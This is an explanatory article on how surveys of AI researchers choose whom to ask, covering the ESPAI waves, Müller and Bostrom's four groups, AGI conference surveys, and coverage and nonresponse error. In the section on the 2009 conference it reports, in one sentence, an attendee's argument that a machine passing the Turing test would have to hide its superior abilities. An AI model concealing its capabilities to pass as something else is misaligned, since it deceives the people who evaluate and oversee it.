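# Who Counts as an AI Expert: Sampling Frames in Surveys of AI Researchers

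## What is a sampling frame, and why does it matter who is asked about AI?

Surveys of AI experts collect the opinions of people who work on artificial intelligence, mainly about when machines will match human abilities and how much good or harm will follow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists nine such surveys from 2009 to 2019. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. No register of AI experts exists, so whoever runs a survey must first decide who counts as an expert.

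Who is asked can change the answer a good deal. In the early 2010s the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups with different claims to AI expertise. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance that AI causes an "existential catastrophe", such as human extinction, at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. A reporter with only one group's answers could have presented them as the view of AI experts.

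A 2022 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues shows a similar spread. Grace and colleagues report its median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100: 4.75% among general specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts, and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. The panels were small (the 95% interval for the AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10%), so the difference between 3% and 4.75% is weak evidence that the first two groups disagree. The gap between those groups and the superforecasters is harder to attribute to chance.

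Surveys of different groups of researchers often ask different questions too. In the 2023 ESPAI, half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, drew on a later survey of over 4,000 researchers and reported that they mostly are not. But that survey asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for a probability. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still name something else as their main worry, so the two findings may not conflict.

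### The people on the list

A survey involves four groups that should be kept distinct. The *target population* is the people whose views the researchers want to describe. The *sampling frame* is the list from which they choose whom to contact. The *sample* is the people they contact, and the *respondents* are those who reply.

Grace and colleagues wanted the views of AI researchers for the 2023 ESPAI. Their sampling frame was a list of people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. They wrote to everyone on the list whose address they could find, so the sample was nearly the whole frame. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. For the 2022 survey, they had written to a random half of the authors at two venues.

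A list of people who have published papers, like this one, is a publication-based frame. Five of the six venues are conferences. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) concentrate on machine learning, the study of programs that improve by training on data. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) also cover the rest of the field, including planning and logical reasoning. The sixth venue is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

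Computer scientists usually publish their finished work as conference papers, whereas in most sciences a conference talk previews a journal article. Conference reviewers in computer science judge the full text, the organizers reject most submissions, and the accepted papers appear within months. A journal can take a year or more, which in machine learning is long enough for a result to become outdated. Conference publishing is convenient for survey researchers because it gives them a new public list of names every year, but the list excludes anyone who works on AI and does not publish at these conferences.

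### What the respondents forecast

Most of these surveys ask about some version of three outcomes. Under the ESPAI definition, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

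The 2023 forecast gives HLMI an even chance by 2047 and FAOL an even chance by 2116. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be closer, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are so far apart. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher. The gap cannot reflect a difference between two kinds of expert, because respondents were assigned to the questions at random.

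The same method shows a second effect of wording. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed numbers of years. For HLMI, the respondents who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The form of the question alone can therefore double the forecast, so when two surveys differ in both wording and sampling frame, nobody can tell from the results how much each contributed.

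The third outcome is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In 2023, ESPAI respondents were again randomly given one of three versions of the question: a general one, one restricted to human inability to control advanced AI, and one with a hundred-year limit. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Every respondent also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

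The mean and median differ because the answers are lopsided. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean is about 15%. If the most worried person moves from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to about 21% and the median stays at 5%. The median therefore describes a typical respondent, while the highest answers strongly affect the mean. A headline that doesn't specify which figure it gives can mislead by a factor of two or three.

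Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them to estimate that person's probability for every date, then averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. This is the *aggregate forecast*. Some respondents answer "never", which the team coded in 2023 as 100 million years. One such answer among a thousand would add a hundred thousand years to a mean of the years, but in the average of curves it is only one flat line among a thousand. The year 2047 is an aggregate forecast, so it need not be the year that the middle respondent had in mind.

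### Errors of coverage and of response

*Coverage error* arises when the frame omits some of the target population or includes people outside it. *Total Survey Error framework*, a course text on survey methods, gives an example in which an analyst wants the mean earnings of a firm's ten employees and works from an old staff list. The list includes two people who have left the firm and omits two who have joined. Even if the analyst interviewed everyone on the list, the mean would be 1,515, which is 40 above the true figure of 1,475.

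A sampling frame has undercoverage when it omits people who belong, such as a company researcher who never publishes in a survey of conference authors. It has overcoverage when it includes people who do not belong. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* records that in May 2022 another team invited Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI Impacts researcher, to take its survey as an AI expert, though he was not one. The glossary entry in the University of Michigan's *Coverage error* instead uses "out-of-scope" for outsiders and "overcoverage" for a person who is on the list more than once.

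Coverage error is easy to confuse with sampling error, the random variation that arises when researchers contact only part of a list. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not coverage error. For instance, the uncertainty band around the 2023 HLMI forecast is narrower than the 2022 band, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample, not to any convergence of opinion. The band describes how precisely the survey estimated the views of authors at six venues, and it doesn't cover researchers who publish elsewhere or not at all.

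*Nonresponse error* arises when the people who ignore or refuse the invitation differ from those who reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was on the ESPAI list, so the frame covered him. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were asked from the perspective of existential risk. If many skeptics declined for the same reason, the published risk figures would be too high, no matter how good the list was.

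AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method gives fairly strong evidence that people with a cause to promote did not produce the 5% median estimate for extinction. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. This evidence does less to rule out unmeasured differences between the 15% who replied and the 85% who did not.

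Reducing undercoverage can increase nonresponse. Eckman and Kreuter (2017), in *The Undercoverage-Nonresponse Tradeoff*, treat each person as having both a likelihood of being on the frame and a likelihood of responding. When the same people have a low likelihood of both, adding them to the frame mostly replaces undercoverage with nonresponse. A survey team that listed the staff of secretive companies, for example, might find that few of them reply.

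### How far a missing group moves the result

The size of a coverage error follows from simple arithmetic. Let *W* be the share of the target population that is missing from the frame, *C* the average among the people on the frame, and *M* the average among the missing. If the frame contains no outsiders, the true average *T* for the whole target population is

T = (1 − W) × C + W × M

and subtracting this from the frame's average leaves

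C − T = W × (C − M).

The frame's average minus the target population's average equals the share of the population missing from the frame times the difference between the average for the people covered and the average for the people missing. Suppose 10% of AI researchers are not on the list, and 40% of them hold some view, compared with 10% of the researchers on the list. The true figure is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13%. The survey finds 10%, which is 3 points too low, as the formula gives: 0.1 × (10 − 40) = −3.

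Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, used an American telephone survey on health with 402,578 respondents to estimate what a web survey would have found, given that 15% of adults did not use the internet. Of the internet users, 14.8% reported fair or poor health, against 38.2% of the rest. Multiplying this 23.4-point gap by the 15% who were offline gives 3.5 points, the amount by which a web survey would have understated fair or poor health. For smoking, the gap was only 4.3 points and the error 0.7. Among people aged 75 or older, the health gap was narrower, at 15.5 points, but half of them were offline, so the error was 7.7 points.

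The same arithmetic applies to nonresponse, with people who do not reply taking the place of people not listed. Women were about one in ten of the researchers the ESPAI team invited in 2023, and they replied at roughly two-thirds of the usual rate, so they made up between 6% and 7% of respondents. Even if their views on some question differed from men's by 20 points, the shortfall would move the average by less than one point. In AI surveys, however, researchers seldom know the size of the group that worries them most or how far its views differ, because nobody has counted the AI experts who do not publish or polled them separately.

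The formula works for means and percentages but not directly for medians, though the shift in a median is also limited. If 10% of the target population is missing and every one of them is more worried than the people on the list, the true median is at about the 56th percentile of the list's answers.

The size of the gap depends on why people are missing. Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) compared 406 survey results with and without the roughly 18% of its American panel who answered by mail. More than two-thirds of the results differed by a point or less. Only nine differed by five points or more, and all nine concerned the use of the internet or digital technology. For example, a web-only survey put daily internet use at 82%, while the full panel put it at 69%. Being offline had little to do with most opinions, but it directly affected the answer to that question.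 Surveys of AI researchers face a similar problem, because a list of conference authors is likely to miss staff of the companies that train the most capable models, and they may know better than others how capable those models are.

There are few such people. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories chose themselves, so they are not a survey sample, but their number gives a sense of scale. If none of them are among the roughly 20,000 researchers on the ESPAI list, they make up 5.5% of the two groups combined. If 70% of the signatories and 30% of the listed researchers held some view, a survey of the listed researchers alone would underestimate its share in the combined group by 2.2 points.

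The conference list would be a good frame for finding out what the profession thinks, since an error of 2.2 points is trivial. But the same survey is off by 40 points for someone who wants to know what the best informed think and believes that the employees are the best informed. Surveying the profession requires a broad list that counts everyone once, while surveying the best informed requires a rule for who is well informed, and any such rule is open to dispute. Company staff see unreleased systems, but they also have jobs and shares at stake. Grace and colleagues caution that even their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

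A broad survey also can't easily do both jobs. If employees had made up 5.5% of respondents in 2023, there would have been about 150 of them. To keep the questionnaire short, the ESPAI team sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so between 8 and 77 employees would have answered each of those questions.

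## How is a list of AI experts made from conference papers?

To build a publication-based frame, a survey team picks venues and a year, lists everyone who published there, and looks for their email addresses. The 2023 ESPAI is the easiest wave to follow because the team released a count for almost every step.

### From papers to answers

Grace and colleagues took about 21,800 names from the papers that the six venues published in 2022, then searched for email addresses in those papers, in other AI papers and elsewhere. They found 20,066 addresses, or 92%. They emailed all of them in October 2023, and 1,607 emails bounced or failed, which left 18,459.

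Roughly 15% of the people who met the rule therefore never had a chance to answer. The losses are probably heaviest among people with short publication records, because universities often close a student's account after graduation and a search through other papers works best for people who have written other papers. The effect on the results should still be small, since by the formula for coverage error, the missing 15% would have to differ from the rest by 20 points to move a percentage by 3 points.

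AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also tested whether payment would bring in more replies. The team put the addresses in random order, offered $50 each to the first 1,003 people, and offered nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes, so the payment came to nearly $190 an hour.

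Everyone received an announcement before the invitation and at least four reminders after it. If the team wrote only once, perhaps half of the respondents in a typical wave would be missing. When Katja Grace, who leads the series, tested different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitation, the versions with different logos drew replies from 8% to 9% of recipients, while AI Impacts puts the usual rate after several reminders at about 17%.

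In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, and the team counted the 2,778 who answered at least one question as respondents. Dividing 2,778 by the 18,459 working addresses gives the published response rate of 15%. Dividing it by all 21,800 names gives 13%, so comparing response rates between surveys requires checking what each team divided by.

### The four waves

The sampling frame for the first wave, in 2016, was researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. Grace and four co-authors contacted 1,634 people, and 352 responded. They published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018).

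The 2022 wave used 2021 papers from the same two conferences. Another research team wanted to survey the same authors, so the two teams divided the names at random. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the ESPAI team then contacted about 4,271 people. Halving a list at random adds sampling error but no coverage error. AI Impacts also recontacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a related one from 2019, to compare the same people's answers over time. They formed a separate panel, though someone could belong to both groups.

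| Wave | Papers that put a person on the list | People contacted | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 (random half of authors) | about 4,271 | 738 | 17.3% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15.0% of working addresses |
| 2024 | "Top AI venues", probably the same six | tens of thousands | 1,580 | probably below 8% |

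The mailing grew almost fivefold between 2022 and 2023. Writing to all the authors instead of half would alone have doubled it to about 8,500. The 2023 survey also added four venues, and 1,375 (42%) of the 3,270 people who opened it had published only at those venues. The rest of the growth came from NeurIPS and ICML, which had more authors in 2022 than in 2021.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 respondents only as researchers who had published at top AI venues. These are probably the same six venues as in 2023, because AI Impacts' account of the method, written after the 2024 survey, lists the move from two venues to six in 2023 as one of the biggest differences between waves. The same account says the 2024 invitation went to "tens of thousands" of people. If that means at least 20,000, fewer than 8% replied, about half the 2023 rate. On that reading,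 the 2024 survey had 1,198 fewer respondents because a smaller share of people replied, not because the list had shrunk. AI Impacts calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 survey had more respondents.

A lower response rate does not by itself bias a survey, but it leaves more room for bias. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a quick way to explain why, and twelve did. Two of them objected to what they expected such research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve replies are too few to show why tens of thousands of others did not take part.

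### One paper, one place

A person needs only one paper at one listed venue to be on the list, regardless of how many co-authors the paper has or how much the person contributed. A first-year doctoral student who ran some of a paper's experiments gets the same invitation as the professor who has led the lab for twenty years, and their answers count equally.

Research groups usually have many junior members and one head, so most people on the list are junior. Suppose a professor supervises fifteen students, and each student publishes one paper that year with the professor as the only co-author. The group adds sixteen names to the list, and the professor is about 6% of them. If the survey had sampled authorships at random instead of people, the professor would account for fifteen of the group's thirty authorships, or half. The two methods could give different answers about the same field because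 sampling authorships gives more weight to people who publish more, while sampling people represents the workforce.

Differences in who replies shift the sample slightly further toward less-cited authors. Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as everyone they contacted, so a list with 20% such authors would yield about 14% among respondents. The effect on the results depends on whether senior researchers hold different views. In 2023, seniority made little difference to the probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

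Authors who publish at several of the venues also count only once. People who opened the 2023 survey had published at 1.3 of the six venues on average, and 529 of them had published at one of the original two and one of the added four. A team that combined the six author lists without removing duplicates would invite anyone on several lists more than once.

### Publishing every year

The list covers a single year of papers, so a researcher's chance of being on it depends on how often he or she publishes at the listed venues. Someone who publishes there every third year has a one-in-three chance of appearing in any given year's list.

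A list made from one year of papers can over-represent people who publish often. In a field where 10,000 people publish every year and 30,000 publish once every three years, a one-year list would include all 10,000 of the first group and about 10,000 of the second. The regular publishers would be half of the list but only a quarter of the field. If they also expected faster progress than the others, the survey would make the field as a whole seem to expect faster progress than it does.

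A team could correct this in two ways. It could collect papers from three years instead of one, which would bring in all 40,000 people in the example, but more of their addresses would be out of date. Or it could ask respondents how often they had published in the past three years and give triple weight to those who had published once. ESPAI uses one year of papers and averages its respondents' forecasts with equal weight.

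People who publish every year receive the survey more often. An author with papers at NeurIPS in 2021, 2022 and 2023 would qualify for three waves in a row, although the 2022 survey went to only a random half of eligible authors. Each wave is meant to be a fresh sample, but some people are likely to answer more than once, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients are increasingly likely to know the survey already.

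The one-year rule also makes the list slightly out of date. Authors submitted papers to ICLR 2022 in autumn 2021, two years before the 2023 survey went out. The list left out anyone who entered the field after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and first published in 2023, but it still included people who published their last paper in 2022 and then left AI research.

### Publishing elsewhere, or not at all

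The six venues cover only part of the field. Researchers in computer vision, robotics and natural language processing have large conferences of their own, and those who publish only there do not get an ESPAI invitation. A 2022 survey of authors at computational linguistics conferences, by Julian Michael and colleagues, had a target population of 6,323, some of whom also publish at the six venues. Whether researchers count as AI experts therefore depends partly on where they publish. It also depends on luck, since a researcher whose only paper was rejected in 2022 was not on the list for 2023.

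The list leaves out people who build AI systems but don't publish papers. It also includes some people few would call AI researchers, such as a physician who supplied medical images for a machine learning paper and is listed as a coauthor.

Whether these are errors depends on the target population. If the survey is meant to describe people who published at the six venues in 2022, the frame is nearly perfect, missing only people without a working address. The title *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* accordingly refers only to authors. The frame is incomplete when someone reports the results as the opinion of AI researchers or AI experts, which are larger and vaguer groups. The paper's abstract mentions "researchers who had published" at top venues in its first sentence and refers only to respondents after that, so a reader who skips that sentence misses the qualification.

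### The case for the rule

AI Impacts defends the method by contrasting it with "less transparent judgments of expertise or organic spread". In organic spread, people pass a survey link to colleagues, which lets anyone with a cause recruit allies. A fixed list and private links make this difficult. A few people wrote to the ESPAI team to check that colleagues with an interest in AI safety had received an invitation. They could remind those colleagues to reply but could not add anyone who had not published at a listed venue.

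A fixed list also lets researchers study the people who do not reply. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents by gender, region, citations, year of starting a doctorate, and work in industry or academia. Most of the groups had replied at similar rates. The largest difference was that people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. With an open link, researchers don't know who saw the invitation and ignored it, so they can't make this comparison.

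The rule is also easy for others to copy. Baobao Zhang and colleagues used it in 2019 to survey researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018. But AI Impacts warns against comparing much of the Zhang team's data directly with ESPAI's, because the team reworded many of the questions.

AI Impacts claims that its method is stronger than that of a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues. That survey had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%, and AI Impacts argues that outsiders cannot check how the researchers chose whom to contact. AI Impacts is judging a competitor, but readers can test the complaint about transparency themselves, because anyone could rebuild the ESPAI list of names from its selection rule and the published proceedings.

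The rule still relies on human judgment about who counts, because conference reviewers choose the papers and the survey team chooses the conferences. AI Impacts describes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the leading machine learning conferences and says that people often consider AAAI and IJCAI "tier 1.5", yet the 2023 paper calls all six venues top-tier. Another team could reasonably have chosen three conferences or ten. But under the rule, the team makes this judgment once, in public, before it knows which individuals it will include.

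### Does writing a paper make someone an expert on AI's future?

The main objection to the rule is that a published paper is little evidence that its author knows when a machine will be able to replace a surgeon or a retail salesperson, two occupations ESPAI asks about. Reviewers at NeurIPS decide whether research is sound and new. A paper showing that a training method converges faster than its rivals is good evidence of skill in machine learning, but the answers to ESPAI's questions about these occupations also depend on surgery, retail and robotics. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents may lack expertise in the nontechnical factors that shape AI's course.

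Few respondents to the 2023 survey had thought "a great deal" about these questions. Only 7.6% had given that much thought to when machines would reach human level, and only 10.3% to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. About 200 respondents, roughly one in fourteen, gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a 50% chance that machines could do something within ten years and a 30% chance within twenty. This is impossible, because anything that happens within ten years has also happened within twenty. Some of them may have thought that their answers had to add up to 100%. The team discarded the faulty answers, but the mistake suggests that people who publish at good conferences are not necessarily practiced at forecasting.

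People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. AI Impacts argues that a survey can refute this claim without showing that any respondent is good at forecasting, because the claim is about what people in the field believe. This argument gives much less support to the dates in the forecasts, which are useful only if the respondents know something about the future.

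A survey team could instead choose people for their knowledge of the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers in between. It had two criteria for experts, which were at least two years of professional work on AI risk and at least three substantive publications or similar contributions. Of the 272 experts, 228 met both criteria, 41 met only the first and 3 met only the second, so either one was enough.

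Experts chosen for substantive contributions to work on the dangers of AI have spent far more time on the subject than the average conference author. But someone has to decide which contributions are substantive, and people who think the dangers are slight have less reason to spend two years working on them. A panel chosen this way is therefore likely to be more worried than the field as a whole, even if every member is well informed. The ESPAI rule largely avoids that problem because someone who wrote a paper on image recognition gets onto the list regardless of their views on extinction.

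## Do people who work on general AI expect it sooner than other researchers?

People who attend conferences on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, usually expect human-level AI sooner than other researchers do, by about ten years in the best-known comparison. Researchers who believe that machines will never match people can still publish at NeurIPS, but they have little reason to attend an AGI conference. AGI researchers also appear often in the older surveys. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular.

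### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent the same short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They called this high-level machine intelligence. The ESPAI team later used the same term for a harder target, which covers every task.

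In November 2012, Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 88 participants of "Philosophy and Theory of AI", a conference Müller had organized in Thessaloniki a year earlier. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and many doubted that progress would be easy.

The AGI group came from two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AGI and one on its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom organized the impacts conference and hosted the other. They announced the survey to the 111 participants there and sent it out about ten days later.

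In April 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published AI researchers. They could not get the members' individual addresses, so they wrote to the association's mailing list of about 250 people.

The fourth group was the 100 most cited living AI authors. In May 2013 Müller and Bostrom took an all-time citation ranking from Microsoft Academic Search, a database of papers, and replaced the authors who had died. Citations build up over a career, so this group was older than the average academic.

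| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy-of-AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All responses pooled | about 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |
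| Four groups weighted equally | | | about 2047 | 14% |

For the last column, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume human-level AI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. They labeled the worst outcome "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

The AGI attendees' median date was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups'. This is only limited evidence of a real difference, because the samples were small, with 72 AGI attendees and 26 to 43 people in each other group. The gap also depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. The mean year was 2073 for the AGI attendees and 2072 for the most cited authors. Neither average includes the people who answered "never", as seven did at the 50% mark.

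The groups disagreed more about what would happen after machines reached human level. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of that point. The medians in the other three groups were between 50% and 60%. Asked which lines of research would contribute most, 46% of the AGI attendees chose whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, compared with none of the most cited authors.

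Views on when human-level AI would arrive were partly separate from fears about it. Attendees of the philosophy conference gave dates close to those of the Greek researchers and the most cited authors, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe were much closer to those of the AGI attendees. Müller and Bostrom described the split on catastrophe as one between "theoretical" groups (the philosophy and AGI conferences) and "technical" ones. "Theoretical" describes the AGI attendees badly, since Müller and Bostrom reported that the vast majority of them did technical work. The same grouping produces the figures of about 20% and 7% that Astral Codex Ten attributed to speculative and ordinary technical fields. Weighted by respondents, the average probability of catastrophe was 22% for the philosophy and AGI conferences and 7% for the other two groups.

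### What the pooled figure depends on

AGI attendees made up 20% of the people invited and 42% of those who answered, while members of the Greek association made up 46% of the people invited and 15% of those who answered. As a result, the pooled median is 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the median in every other group was at least eight years later.

Weighting the four groups equally makes the result later and less pessimistic. The average of the four medians is (2048 + 2040 + 2050 + 2050) / 4 = 2047. This is an approximation, because calculating the exact equal-weight median requires the individual answers. But the exact figure must lie between the lowest and highest group medians, so no weighting could move the pooled date outside 2040 to 2050.

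Giving the four groups equal weight lowers the probability of an extremely bad outcome from 18% to (18 + 24 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 14%. Weighting the published group means by the number of respondents gives 17%, so about one point of that drop probably comes from rounding or skipped questions. Müller and Bostrom report that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, based on a pooled 31%, which becomes 28% with equal weights.

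There is no particular reason to weight the four groups equally, since equal weights make one Greek respondent count nearly three times as much as one AGI attendee. Weighting by the number of people invited gives 12% for the extremely bad outcome. But the four groups together are not a sample of any population. An estimate for AI researchers in general should give the AGI conferences very little weight, because Müller and Bostrom describe the people pursuing general AI directly as a small minority. The estimate would then be close to the 6% and 8% of the Greek and most cited researchers. The 2023 ESPAI, which used a much broader list of researchers, found a mean of 9% on a similar question.

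Müller and Bostrom's invitations also made some people more likely to reply than others. The email carried both their names and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, and participants in the philosophy and AGI conferences knew them as the hosts. Several people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom invited them once but counted their answers in each group, so the 170 responses came from fewer than 170 people.

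The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference and a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether other skeptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 nonrespondents from the philosophy conference and the most cited authors and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most cited authors expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median, which does not support the worry that skeptics were missing. But three responses are too few to settle the question, and a skeptic as firm as Dreyfus would probably have ignored the second request too.

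### The conferences of 2009 and 2018

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 attendees at a conference held by AGI researchers in Washington, DC, in March 2009. All but four were actively doing AI research, and six were doctoral students. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a third-grade school exam, passing the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. The median years for a 50% chance were 2030 for the exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for the science.

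The attendees agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones, but they disagreed about the order of those three. One argued that the Turing test would be harder than Nobel-level science, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as human. The attendees also disagreed widely about the danger. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) report in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that four of the 21 put the chance of a harmful outcome above 60%, whether an open-source project, the US military or a private company built human-level AI first.

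A 2006 poll at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, had a contrary result. It asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their own results broadly agreed with this poll, which is hard to accept because 82% of the Dartmouth respondents did not expect such machines before 2056. The wording of the questions explains an unknown share of the difference, since simulating every aspect of intelligence is a harder test than conversation.

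Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, avoided that problem by asking attendees of different conferences the same forecasting questions in one summer. In July 2018 they approached people at random at ICML and IJCAI, which were meeting back to back in Stockholm. In August they did the same in Prague at a conference on human-level AI that included that year's AGI conference. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. By those counts, 42% of the Stockholm addresses and 38% of the Prague ones led to a complete response, which does not match the rates printed in the paper, 37.5% and 50.6%. If the counts are right, the Prague attendees were no more likely to respond than the Stockholm ones, unlike the AGI attendees in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

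The questions avoided the term AGI and asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. For 90% and 99%, respondents also gave dates for a single, broadly capable system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues then compared how long attendees of the Prague and Stockholm conferences thought it would take to reach a 50% chance of each outcome, controlling for occupation, region and gender. For half of all tasks, Prague attendees' forecasts were 31% shorter, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). For the four harder cases, they were 46% to 54% shorter. If a Stockholm attendee expected a single system to do 99% of tasks in 50 years, a similar Prague attendee would have expected it in about 23.

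*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that the Prague attendees saw an even chance that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 15 years, compared with 25 years for the whole sample. People at the different conferences made similar forecasts for the following decade but disagreed about the distant and extreme cases, where nobody can extrapolate from existing systems with much confidence.

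### Did they choose the field because they were optimists?

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers three explanations for such gaps. People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it (selection). People who work on AGI may see evidence that others have not yet seen (expertise). They may also underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do (the planning fallacy).

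Selection alone can produce a large gap between AGI researchers and others. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally informed researchers, half of whom expect human-level AI in 20 years and half in 60. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second take up AGI research, a conference they all attend will have 50 people who expect it in 20 years and five who expect it in 60. More than 90% of attendees will expect human-level AI in 20 years, although the field is evenly split.

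Expertise could produce the same survey results. All 55 attendees might have first expected human-level AI in 60 years, with 50 of them changing their forecast to 20 years after working on the problem. A survey would again find 50 people saying 20 years and five saying 60. If the AGI researchers learned something from the work, others should move toward their forecasts, but if they were optimists from the start, their agreement with one another isn't evidence that they are right.

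Grace looked for signs of each explanation in public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Grace reasoned that the planning fallacy would shorten all the forecasts by the same proportion, selection would make the AGI researchers resemble the most optimistic part of the wider field, and expertise might narrow the range of dates. She concluded that all three would produce similar graphs and that the data roughly fit each of them. The explanations would have been hard to tell apart with only 13 predictions from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, made over at least 12 years.

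AI Impacts argues that selection bias is probably no larger than the whole gap between the groups, about two decades, because the other likely causes of the gap push in the same direction. Nearly all of any such bias would be in the AGI group's forecasts. For example, if 5% of a field leaves for AGI research and the two groups' forecasts then differ by 20 years on average, the AGI researchers' average is 19 years earlier than the whole field's, while everyone else's is only one year later.

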